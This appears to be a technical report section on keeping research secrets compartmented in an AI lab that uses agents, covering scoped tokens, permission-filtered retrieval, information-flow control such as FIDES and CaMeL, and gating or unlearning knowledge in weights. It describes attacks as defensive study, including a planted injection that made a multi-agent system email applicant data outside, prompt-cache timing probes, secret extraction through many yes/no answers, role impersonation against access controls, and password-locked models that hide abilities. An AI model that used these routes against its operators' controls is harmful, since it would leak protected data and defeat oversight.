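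Tighter limits on what the agent could read would probably not have helped, because the exposure resulted from an employee acting on its advice. If the agent's token had let it read the forum but not post to it, the answer would have gone only to the engineer, who could have checked it first. Tokens should therefore specify which actions an agent can take as well as which compartments it can access.

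### Sub-agents and narrower tokens

Agents often start sub-agents. If each sub-agent inherits its parent's full token, they all have as much access as the orchestrator. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains online identity standards, describes chains of sub-agents whose rights are not clearly narrowed as a major unsolved problem. A laboratory can narrow these rights in two main ways.

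The first is token exchange, an extension of OAuth, the standard that lets a program access a service on a person's behalf without their password. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* explains that the request can contain a subject token for the person whose authority is being used, an actor token for the program doing the work, and the service and permissions requested. The authorization server checks these and returns a new token for that service. If an orchestrator working for the engineer holds {SUMMIT, HARBOR} and needs a sub-agent to measure inference speed, the server gives the sub-agent a token for {HARBOR}. This narrowing depends on the server's policy, so the laboratory must configure the server to refuse any request for access the parent agent lacks.

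Uber already works this way. Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* describes the design Uber published in May 2026, in which an on-call agent calls an investigation agent, which calls a gateway to other tools. At each call, a token exchange narrows the permissions and records who is acting for whom.

The second way is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting a server. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K:

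s₀ = HMAC(K, token ID)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "HARBOR only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 14:30")

The orchestrator receives the token ID and s₀. It adds the two conditions and gives the sub-agent the ID, the conditions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The sub-agent can add a third condition by using s₂ as the next key. It would need s₁ to remove the time limit, and it cannot calculate s₁ from s₂. The file store has K, so it can recompute the whole chain, compare the result and check that the request meets every condition.

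Macaroons suit an orchestrator that starts hundreds of short-lived sub-agents, because the orchestrator can narrow each sub-agent's token without waiting for a server. But the central log has no record of a sub-agent until that sub-agent makes a request. Token exchange is slower but records every step, so it is better when the laboratory must be able to reconstruct who had access. Neither method controls what sub-agents report to the orchestrator.

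### How many live tokens a thief could find

Suppose FrontierOrg runs 2,000 agent sessions a day and issues one token for each. If sessions start evenly through the day, the average number of live tokens is the number issued per day multiplied by their lifetime in days. With a lifetime of 30 minutes, or 1/48 of a day, about 42 tokens are live on average.

| | 30-day standing tokens | 30-minute task tokens |
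|---|---|---|
| Live tokens at any moment | 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 | 2,000 ÷ 48 ≈ 42 |
| Average time left on a stolen live token | 15 days | 15 minutes |

The shorter lifetime cuts the number of live tokens by a factor of 1,440. A thief who copies a month of carelessly kept logs finds 60,000 tokens in either case. All of them work if they are standing tokens, but only about 42 work if they are task tokens, and those expire within half an hour.

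Real workloads change the figures but not the conclusion. If all the sessions start within an eight-hour working day, about 125 task tokens are live during those hours. If every session runs for four hours and renews its token throughout, the average is about 333. If all the agents shared one key, a thief would have only one credential to find, but it would give access to everything. The laboratory therefore has to limit what each token can access as well as how many are live.

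Short token lifetimes give little protection against an intruder who already controls the machine where an agent runs. The intruder can use each new token as it arrives, and fifteen minutes is enough time to copy a one-sentence secret. NIST recommends binding tokens to their holders with protocols such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which require the sender to prove that it also holds a private key. A token copied from a log is then useless without the key, but an intruder on the machine may be able to use the key too.

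The token service is also an attractive target, because anyone who controls it can issue tokens for every compartment. At ISL4, where each compartment has its own encryption keys, it would make sense to give each one its own token service too.

### What the standards leave open

Most of the necessary technology exists, but nobody has settled how to combine it for agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding agent-specific credentials to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, so that a user can restrict what an agent does and others can trace who authorized it. The OpenID Foundation is developing AuthZEN, a common way for services to request access decisions from an outside policy engine. With it, FrontierOrg's file store, code repository and training cluster could all apply the same compartment rules.

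NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 as a first step toward a practical guide. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By November the center had released a summary of the responses and was still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI").

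A central question for compartmentalization, which the paper raises, is how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. Giving the agent a token for each source does not resolve this. The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit that laboratories already go well beyond when they let agents work on their research secrets.

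The NCCoE project also excludes systems that consist only of a language model and its training data, where credentials are of little use. Credentials control only what an agent can open, so they do not restrict information it already has. Whatever an instance has read stays in its context until the laboratory wipes it, even after the token expires. If FrontierOrg's general model had absorbed ALPINE's recipe in training, an agent with a token for SUMMIT alone could describe the recipe to Chen without opening a file, and the access log would not record the disclosure.

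## Limiting what an agent can retrieve, read and remember

An access token determines which data stores an agent can open, but a research agent rarely requests a file by name. It sends a query to a search system, which selects what the agent reads. A laboratory therefore has to control what the search returns, as well as the notes, logs and caches that remain after the task ends.

### From the store to the context

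Software prepares documents for search by cutting them into chunks, usually a few paragraphs long. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. A vector database stores the embeddings, the text and each chunk's label. When an agent asks a question, the system embeds the question and copies the chunks with the nearest embeddings into the agent's context.

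The system can check permissions before or after the search. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a tenth of FrontierOrg's chunks, each search returns ten, and permission is unrelated to relevance. If the system searches everything and filters afterwards, only about one of the ten results will be permitted. About 35% of searches (0.9¹⁰) will return nothing, and the system would need to fetch about 100 chunks to end up with ten. If it filters first, it searches only the permitted chunks and returns ten of them.

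Real searches go somewhat better, because an agent in SUMMIT mostly searches for information about data curation and its best matches tend to be SUMMIT documents. But filtering after retrieval is also the weakest design for security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the store has already released the forbidden chunk by the time the filter runs, so a single faulty filter is enough to let it reach the model.

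The third design gives each group its own index. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate index for each role took 27 times as much storage as one shared index, because many documents had to be copied for several roles. The paper's system copies only some documents. It used 1.4 times as much storage as a filtered shared index and answered queries up to six times as fast.

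Compartments can avoid most of this duplication. If FrontierOrg builds one index for each label rather than for each group of readers, every chunk belongs in exactly one index. With three tiers and at most two compartments per document, it needs no more than 33 indexes. An agent with restricted clearance for SUMMIT and HARBOR would search eight of them, since it may read two tiers and four combinations of compartments (neither, either one or both). The main drawback is the time it takes to search several indexes and merge the results.

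| Design | Permitted results in the example | Main weakness | Rating in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index, filtered first | 10 | Depends on every chunk having the right label | Adequate if someone checks the labels |
| Shared index, filtered afterwards | About 1 | The store releases forbidden chunks | Insufficient alone |
| Separate indexes | 10 | Duplication, or several searches per question | Strong for the most sensitive material |

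A laboratory can combine these designs. It could keep internal documents in a shared index, filtering the index before each search and checking the results afterwards, and keep separate indexes for restricted and highly restricted material.

Fixed rules should determine access in every case. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defenses for such systems, describes a test in which permission rules inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Defenses that rely on interpreting wording do worse. The recall of one company's confidentiality filters fell to about 74% when users left out the name of the project they were asking about. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to decide who could see what and reached 85% accuracy, far too low to protect a training recipe. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead controls retrieval with a gate that never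 reads the text of the request, so phrasing cannot influence it.

### Stale labels and leaky indexes

Even a fixed rule fails if the labels are wrong. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, some retrieval defenses remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are randomly corrupted. Labels can also go out of date, because the index holds copies of them. If ALPINE's owner raises 200 documents from restricted to highly restricted and each has 50 chunks, the software must update 10,000 entries. Until it finishes, searches still return some of the chunks to agents that are no longer allowed to read them.

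Two practices reduce this risk. The laboratory should label each chunk with a compartment's name rather than a list of people, so that when someone leaves ALPINE it can update one membership list without relabeling any chunks. The system should also check the original document's current label just before it adds a passage to the context. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this second check as part of a wider move from access control over whole documents to finer control throughout a query.

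Embeddings need as much protection as the text they came from, because they encode much of what it says. An attacker with the same embedding model can train another model to reconstruct the wording. Short passages are the easiest to recover, and a research secret may be only a sentence long. ALPINE's embeddings should therefore be labeled ALPINE and, at ISL4, encrypted with ALPINE's keys.

A search can also leak secrets without returning a document. A title such as "Why we dropped the second data filter" reveals a result to someone who cannot open the file, and a snippet can do the same. An "access denied" message confirms that a file exists, whereas "no results" does not. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists defenses that suppress the signals an outsider could use to infer that a document is in the store. The simplest defense for a laboratory is to return nothing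 about documents the agent may not read, not even how many there are.

### What outlasts a task

Wiping an instance's context removes only one copy of what the instance read. The laboratory has to decide whether to separate each remaining copy from other compartments, label it or erase it.

| What remains | How it can leak | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory files | A later instance loads notes from another compartment | Separate, with one memory store for each label |
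| Shared notes | Colleagues read a passage that someone pasted in from elsewhere | Label each entry |
| Logs of prompts and outputs | Engineers search them while fixing unrelated faults | Label them, then erase them after a fixed period |
| Summaries | The short version no longer shows where it came from | Label them like their sources until a reviewer clears them |
| Prompt caches | Faster replies show that someone else sent the same text | Separate by compartment |
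| Temporary files and exports | Nobody remembers to delete them | Erase automatically |

Security staff need logs, but logs can also retain secrets. RAND recommends write-once media for access records at ISL4, and if someone logged full prompts there, any secret in them would be preserved permanently. The laboratory should therefore keep full prompts in a separate, labeled store that it can erase.

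Prompt caches are an easily overlooked way for information to leak between compartments. A model server often saves its work on a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the second reply faster. Someone in SUMMIT who shares a server with ALPINE could therefore test a guess about ALPINE's prompts by sending it and timing the reply. The cache matches text from the first word onward, so this method can confirm guesses but can't read unknown text directly. Guessing is practical, though, when ALPINE's agents all start from a known template in which only one setting is secret. If that setting has 100 plausible values and the cache is fine-grained enough to distinguish them, a hundred prompts and some repeats would find the right one. Giving each compartment its own cache prevents this, although the laboratory then has to repeat some computation that a shared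 cache would have avoided.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several controls that apply directly to these leftovers. At ISL3, build systems combine the parts of a secret only while a job is running and then remove or restrict access to the result. Computers that handle secrets do not hibernate, because hibernation writes the contents of memory to disk. At ISL4, working copies expire automatically at a set time or when the project ends.

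The framework also restricts where sensitive files, and files derived from them, can go. At ISL3, each sensitive file carries a tag recording its compartment and handling rules, and the operating system uses the tag to block actions such as syncing to an outside cloud service. ISL4 adds file tainting, in which the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, also tags copies, exports and intermediate files made from a tagged file. It then blocks attempts to write them to a USB drive, an unmanaged network folder or an unapproved program unless someone grants an exemption, which it logs.

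File tainting works less well when a language model is involved. An agent may read a tagged file, send the text to a model server on another machine and save the reply. The kernel on the agent's machine can tag everything the agent saves from then on, but the file's tag is not sent with the text in the prompt. The agent's scaffolding therefore has to track labels as well.

Existing guidance offers limited help. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against their list of threats to multi-agent systems, in which shared persistent memory features prominently. The frameworks' scores for data leakage averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale, below the expected minimum of 2, and only one of the nine categories scored lower.

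### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control is a method of tracking labels through a program so that software can decide where data may go. It applies the label rules described earlier to each message and tool call as well as to stored files. In an agent, it has three rules:

1. Every item that enters the context carries a label.
2. Anything the model derives from several items carries their combined label.
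3. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the label of the data with the destination and blocks the call if the destination may not receive it.

A convenient label for an item is the set of people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read something derived from both. The agent may email it to Ben but not to Ana, and may post it in a group chat only if everyone in the chat may read it.

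A second label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a web page, email or other document. Data derived from both trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted. The code can block important actions that untrusted text might have prompted.

These rules are cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used. The software therefore treats every output as if everything in the context had influenced it.

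### FIDES

FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft, applies all three rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, showed how to track labels without letting every document restrict the whole context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data.

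If the planner needs something from the variable, it can query a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools, and limit the form of the answer. In one example from the paper, the planner has to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model reads the email and returns only yes or no. FIDES adds this limit to the answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer while blocking free text from the same email.

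Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated workplaces and 36 attacks that try to hijack the agent. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The task completion figures come from runs without attacks, and the attack counts exclude cases that the researchers found the benchmark had misjudged.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
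|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Policy checks stopped every attack, but across the four workplaces they cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES recovered some of the loss, reaching 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, and the checks probably lower completion rates less with newer ones.

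The same Microsoft group, with collaborators, built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. The FIDES planner gets no information about the policies until the software blocks a call. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and rules in advance so that it can plan around them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, PRUDENTIA with o3-mini completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every important action. *APPA* (2026) addresses the same problem after a call is blocked, using ordinary code to find a permitted way to continue.

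### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a Python program for the task. A quarantined model reads the retrieved data when the program calls for it. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before every tool call. Retrieved text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

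CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but the share of ordinary tasks it completes varies widely between tests. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier figures in which CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each workplace. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three workplaces but only 1.4% in travel. Across 963 attack trials per model, one attack succeeded against o4-mini and none against Gemini. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

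Much of the loss comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that turning on policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed to 18 of 48 (37.5%) with both models it tested. The paper's own agent, Randori, always enforces its rules and completed roughly twice as many. The policies are the part of CaMeL that restricts who receives data, so a laboratory that turned them off to get more work done would lose most of the protection for secrets, though it would keep the protection against hijacking.

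Computer-use agents, which work by looking at a screen and clicking, are harder still to control. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It left out CaMeL's policies because a click at a given point on a screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. An agent that handles research secrets should therefore use tools whose calls name the recipients and files wherever it can.

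### What these systems offer for confidentiality

FIDES and CaMeL mainly address prompt injection. Both assume a trusted user and an attacker who controls some of the data the agent reads. In a compartmentalized laboratory, the data may be entirely reliable, and the user may be someone who should not see it.

FIDES can still protect secrets, because its labels include sets of readers and its rules can block a message to someone outside the set. But its standard rules check only tool calls, on the assumption that the agent's reply to its own user is harmless. Costa and colleagues note that the software can check replies too. A laboratory with compartments would have to turn that check on, or a HARBOR engineer could read an ALPINE secret in the agent's reply.

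The FIDES guarantee covers the direct copying of data but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent starts a large training job only when a secret experiment has succeeded, anyone who can see the job queue learns the result. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking such indirect flows completely would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use any tool with visible effects. The guarantee doesn't cover timing either, so it doesn't prevent timing attacks on a shared prompt cache.

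*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) aims to protect confidentiality. Its software lists every protected record the agent has encountered. Before text goes out, a separate language model compares it with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This comparison can catch paraphrases and coded references. FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, checks policies with ordinary code, although the 2026 paper criticizes it for leaving enforcement to the language model. The new checker relies more on a model's judgment than FIDES does, so it works best as an addition to fixed rules.

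Labels can also disappear when one agent hands text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator asked a database agent for job applicants' details, summarized them and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents treated as untrusted data. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the details to an outside address.

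Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though less with more capable models. These tests ran without policies on who may receive data, so they measured protection against hijacking, not disclosure. But secrecy labels also need to stay attached to the data. If a SUMMIT instance pastes its findings into a plain-text request, the next agent's software cannot trace them to SUMMIT.

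### Label creep and how to limit it

Label creep is the tendency of an agent's label to become more restrictive as the agent reads. Suppose FrontierOrg has 400 researchers and each compartment's list has 40 names, chosen independently. An agent investigating a slow model reads one page from each of three compartments.

| Pages read | Label on everything the agent writes | Expected number of cleared readers |
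|---|---|---|
| HARBOR | {HARBOR} | 40 |
| HARBOR and LANTERN | {HARBOR, LANTERN} | 4 |
| HARBOR, LANTERN and SUMMIT | {HARBOR, LANTERN, SUMMIT} | 0.4 |

After an agent has read three pages, there may be nobody who is on all three access lists and can therefore read its report. Real lists overlap more than this, because research directors are on several, but the engineer who asked the question is probably not on all three. The label applies even to a sentence such as "the test finished at 14:30", which reveals nothing from any of the pages.

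Tests suggest that creep is common. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES flagged 94 of 140 harmless scenarios in which the tracked data never reached the output. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data affected the output only indirectly, through the agent's choices. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, flagged one of the harmless scenarios and missed three of the indirect cases.

The simplest remedy is to start a fresh instance for each task. FrontierOrg could give the HARBOR, LANTERN and SUMMIT pages to three instances, each free to write within its own compartment. This works only when the tasks are separate or someone prepares sanitized summaries, because an orchestrator that reads all three reports takes on the combined label.

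A person can also lower the label, but this is hard to automate safely. PRUDENTIA lets a user declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy, so one approval can replace ten. Its designers deliberately left out an equivalent for secrecy, because whether someone may release private data depends on the situation. A person has to approve each tool call that would send private data out.

The other main remedy is a quarantined reader that returns a narrow, typed answer. Suppose a HARBOR instance needs to know whether LANTERN's new design will fit in the current servers' memory. A reader inside LANTERN, with its own token, opens the specification and returns yes or no. A policy lets that one bit into HARBOR's context without adding LANTERN's label, and the HARBOR instance never sees the design. Costa and colleagues left such restricted answers out of the version of FIDES they tested because few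 AgentDojo tasks needed them. Their results therefore don't show how well this would work in research.

Restricting the type of an answer limits how much information gets out, but small answers add up. A 200-byte secret contains 1,600 bits, so an agent could extract it with 1,600 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, which would take less than a week at 300 a day. The laboratory should set a limit for each project rather than each instance, since a new instance would otherwise start with a new allowance. A single answer can also reveal the whole secret, such as whether ALPINE uses a particular published technique. The owner of each compartment should therefore approve both the questions its reader may answer and the form of the answers.

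## Whether knowledge in a model's weights can be compartmented

Tokens, filtered searches and fresh contexts control what an agent receives while it works, but not what its model learned in training. Suppose FrontierOrg fine-tunes (further trains) its general research model on code, notes and results from all four compartments. The company then has to decide what label to give the weights.

The cautious rule treats training like any other way of combining documents. The weights get the highest tier, and all the compartments, of everything the laboratory trained them on:

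label(weights) = (max(t₁, …, tₙ), C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

The model's output also inherits the label, just as an agent's output inherits the label of its context. In the earlier example of 400 researchers and 40 names per list, the expected number of people on all four lists is 0.04, so under this rule almost nobody may use a model trained on every compartment.

RAND's framework has a looser rule at ISL2, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise laboratories to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to deploy the resulting models only "within the same security boundary". ISL2 has no formal compartments, so the obvious boundary is the whole company. The rule then keeps ALPINE's recipe out of a public chatbot, but any employee may question an internal model that has learned it. From ISL3 upward, the rule protects compartments only if each one counts as a separate boundary.

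Researchers have tried to make models reveal a secret only to some users, and to remove a secret after training. A laboratory could avoid the combined label if either method worked.

### Teaching a model whom to answer

A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to test whether evaluators could uncover abilities that a model hides. They fine-tuned a capable model on strong answers to prompts with the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The resulting model wrote good code when given the password and otherwise imitated the weaker model.

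Anyone who could fine-tune the model could usually remove the lock. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no good ones to train on. Recovery was less reliable when the demonstrations were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate.

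Training also restored abilities locked under other passwords. If FrontierOrg gave each compartment its own password, an engineer who fine-tuned the model on SUMMIT's work might unlock ALPINE's knowledge by accident. The experiments locked general skills rather than individual facts, so they don't show how often this would happen with a recipe. But AI laboratories routinely fine-tune models, so a lock that fine-tuning can remove would not reliably keep compartments separate.

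In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned a similar trigger into an access control. Their secret key was ten random tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. For a question about protected knowledge, the better answer was a full one if the system prompt contained the key and a refusal if it did not. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, which is too many to guess.

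On medical questions, all three models tested scored at least 99.75 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. In a second test, which was closer to protecting a research secret, Liu and colleagues taught the models facts about 200 invented authors and protected the facts about 20 of them. F1 scores ranged from 97 to 99, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 95, because only one test case in eleven called for a refusal. The published precision and recall imply that the three models answered about 1%, 11% and 17% of the questions they should have refused. In a separate test with wrong keys, the models refused every protected question, which is hard to reconcile with those rates.

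SudoLM also has only two levels of access, so it cannot represent FrontierOrg's 16 clearance sets. The key has to be in the model's context, which is as risky as keeping an access token there. The SudoLM paper tests the lock against wrong keys but not against further training.

Two methods from 2026 leave the weights alone and adjust a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call theirs AAAC. They ran sample questions under each department's permissions and averaged the activations to get one "anchor" per department. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. It allows the question if they are close and refuses it if they are far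 away. In between, it shifts them:

h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h)

Here h is the activation, c_p is the anchor for the user's permission, and the cⱼ are the anchors for permissions the user lacks. The formula moves h toward c_p and away from the cⱼ, by amounts that α and β control.

In a simulated company with five departments, AAAC reduced the rate of restricted terms in answers from 2.5–4.7% to 0.5–0.9%, depending on the model. Counting terms can miss secrets that the model paraphrases. Users who pretended to have another role got past the controls in 8–10% of attempts, compared with about 90% without permission rules and about 30% with rules written into the prompt. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.91²⁰).

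*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that permission instructions shift a model's activations in only a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns this small set of directions and a separate adjustment within it for each permission. It leaked restricted information in 0.0% to 2.5% of cases when tested on records from a medical management system with four roles, each with four permission levels. But each question came with a passage containing the relevant information, so the test measured control over secrets in the context, not over secrets learned in training.

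None of these methods removes a secret from the model. AAAC and PERMIT do not change the original weights, so anyone who copies the weights or runs the server can use the model without the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues exclude such tampering from the attacks they consider. SudoLM and password-locking do change the weights, but the knowledge has to stay in them for the key to unlock it.

Gating is cheap, lets one model serve everyone and prevents many accidental disclosures. A laboratory could add it to a model whose users are already cleared for everything the model learned, to keep secrets out of answers they might paste elsewhere. It does not justify a lower label on the weights. It does not justify one on the output either, because even a 1% failure rate would let a secret out within a few hundred questions.

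### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make a chosen text less likely. Another widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disrupts a model's activations on the unwanted subject while preserving them on other text.

A model that stops giving an answer has not necessarily lost it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard. Suppose ALPINE's recipe has a setting Y that could be either 4 or 8. If unlearning has fully removed it, the weights should give no clue to which it was. In the notation of information theory, with θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process, the mutual information is zero:

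I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate whether a large model's weights still contain a fact after unlearning, so researchers tested this indirectly. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining gave no information about the remaining facts, any that the model recovered must have been in the weights all along.

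The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested when the facts had been learned in pretraining, the first stage of training. A former FrontierOrg employee who remembered most of ALPINE's settings could use a model that had supposedly unlearned them to recover the rest.

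Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. With randomly generated birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a rate below 35% is weak evidence that the model recovered any of the removed facts. The result for fine-tuned facts matters because a laboratory would probably add its secrets late in training. But Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset, and they warned that tests of this kind may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

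Later work explains why knowledge returns so easily. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that unlearning often trains neurons to suppress an answer and leaves the knowledge intact. According to *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), retraining on a few facts can restore many because it disables one mechanism that was suppressing them all. Unlearning in several steps, as the paper proposes, made recovery harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that most methods change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which retraining easily restores, and that changes to the minor components lasted longer.

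A laboratory can also reverse unlearning by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not include it. A company that updates its research model every few weeks would run this risk each time. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the three unlearning methods it tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning, or 1,600 examples. The paper also suggests that a developer who still controls the weights can store the change that unlearning made and reapply it after each update with little compute. This does not protect against theft, because a thief can fine-tune a stolen copy without reapplying the change.

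The best counter-evidence comes from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). Across 50 runs, unlearning survived fine-tuning if it happened before the model's performance on other text began to suffer, but fine-tuning could usually reverse any that happened later. Robustness could collapse once the loss on other text rose by as little as 0.1%. A secret that has little to do with the rest of a model's knowledge might be unlearned without exceeding that limit.

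Some tests of unlearning are less relevant to secrecy than they appear. Researchers often test a new method by fine-tuning the model on the forgotten material and measuring how much it relearns. *BLADE* (2026) did this with its own method and its strongest rival, and both became less effective. But someone who has ALPINE's documents to train on already has the secret. Such tests are more relevant to dangerous knowledge that anyone can find in public papers, where the aim is to make learning it slow.

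Slow relearning and missing information are also different properties. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model contains no information about the removed data but recovers in a single training step. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a model that had never learned certain invented facts. Training on those facts still raised its score on them from 0.032 to 0.257. For a research secret, it matters most whether someone who lacks the secret can get it from the model, so the strongest evidence against unlearning here comes from Deeb and Roger's results and the work on harmless fine-tuning.

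### Working out what the training data left out

A laboratory could instead leave a compartment's documents out of the training data. The weights then cannot contain anything found only in those documents, though they may still contain conclusions that follow from the documents used in training.

Suppose FrontierOrg trains a model without an ALPINE note that gives the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. The training data still includes a job log that lists 500,000 updates and a budget sheet that lists a total of 2 trillion tokens. Dividing the tokens by the updates gives a batch size of 4 million tokens. A person would need both files at once to notice this, but a model might connect them without ever having had both in its context.

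Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. As *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data only described this behavior. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples that each gave only part of the information needed to identify a hidden concept. The models could work out the concept and use it in new tasks.

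*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested the reverse inference, from behavior to its source. After learning facts about invented chatbots, GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had written a sample of replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. If the ability grows with model size, a filter that is adequate for one generation of models may not be for the next, but two models are thin evidence for a trend. The paper also points out that this kind of inference is harder to monitor than reasoning in the context, because none of the steps have to appear as text.

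These experiments used invented chatbots and small, purpose-built datasets. They show that a model may still learn a document's contents when the document is left out of its training data, but not that it could reconstruct a full training recipe from a laboratory's other files. The sensible response is to leave out everything labeled ALPINE, including logs and budget sheets, not just the documents that state the secret.

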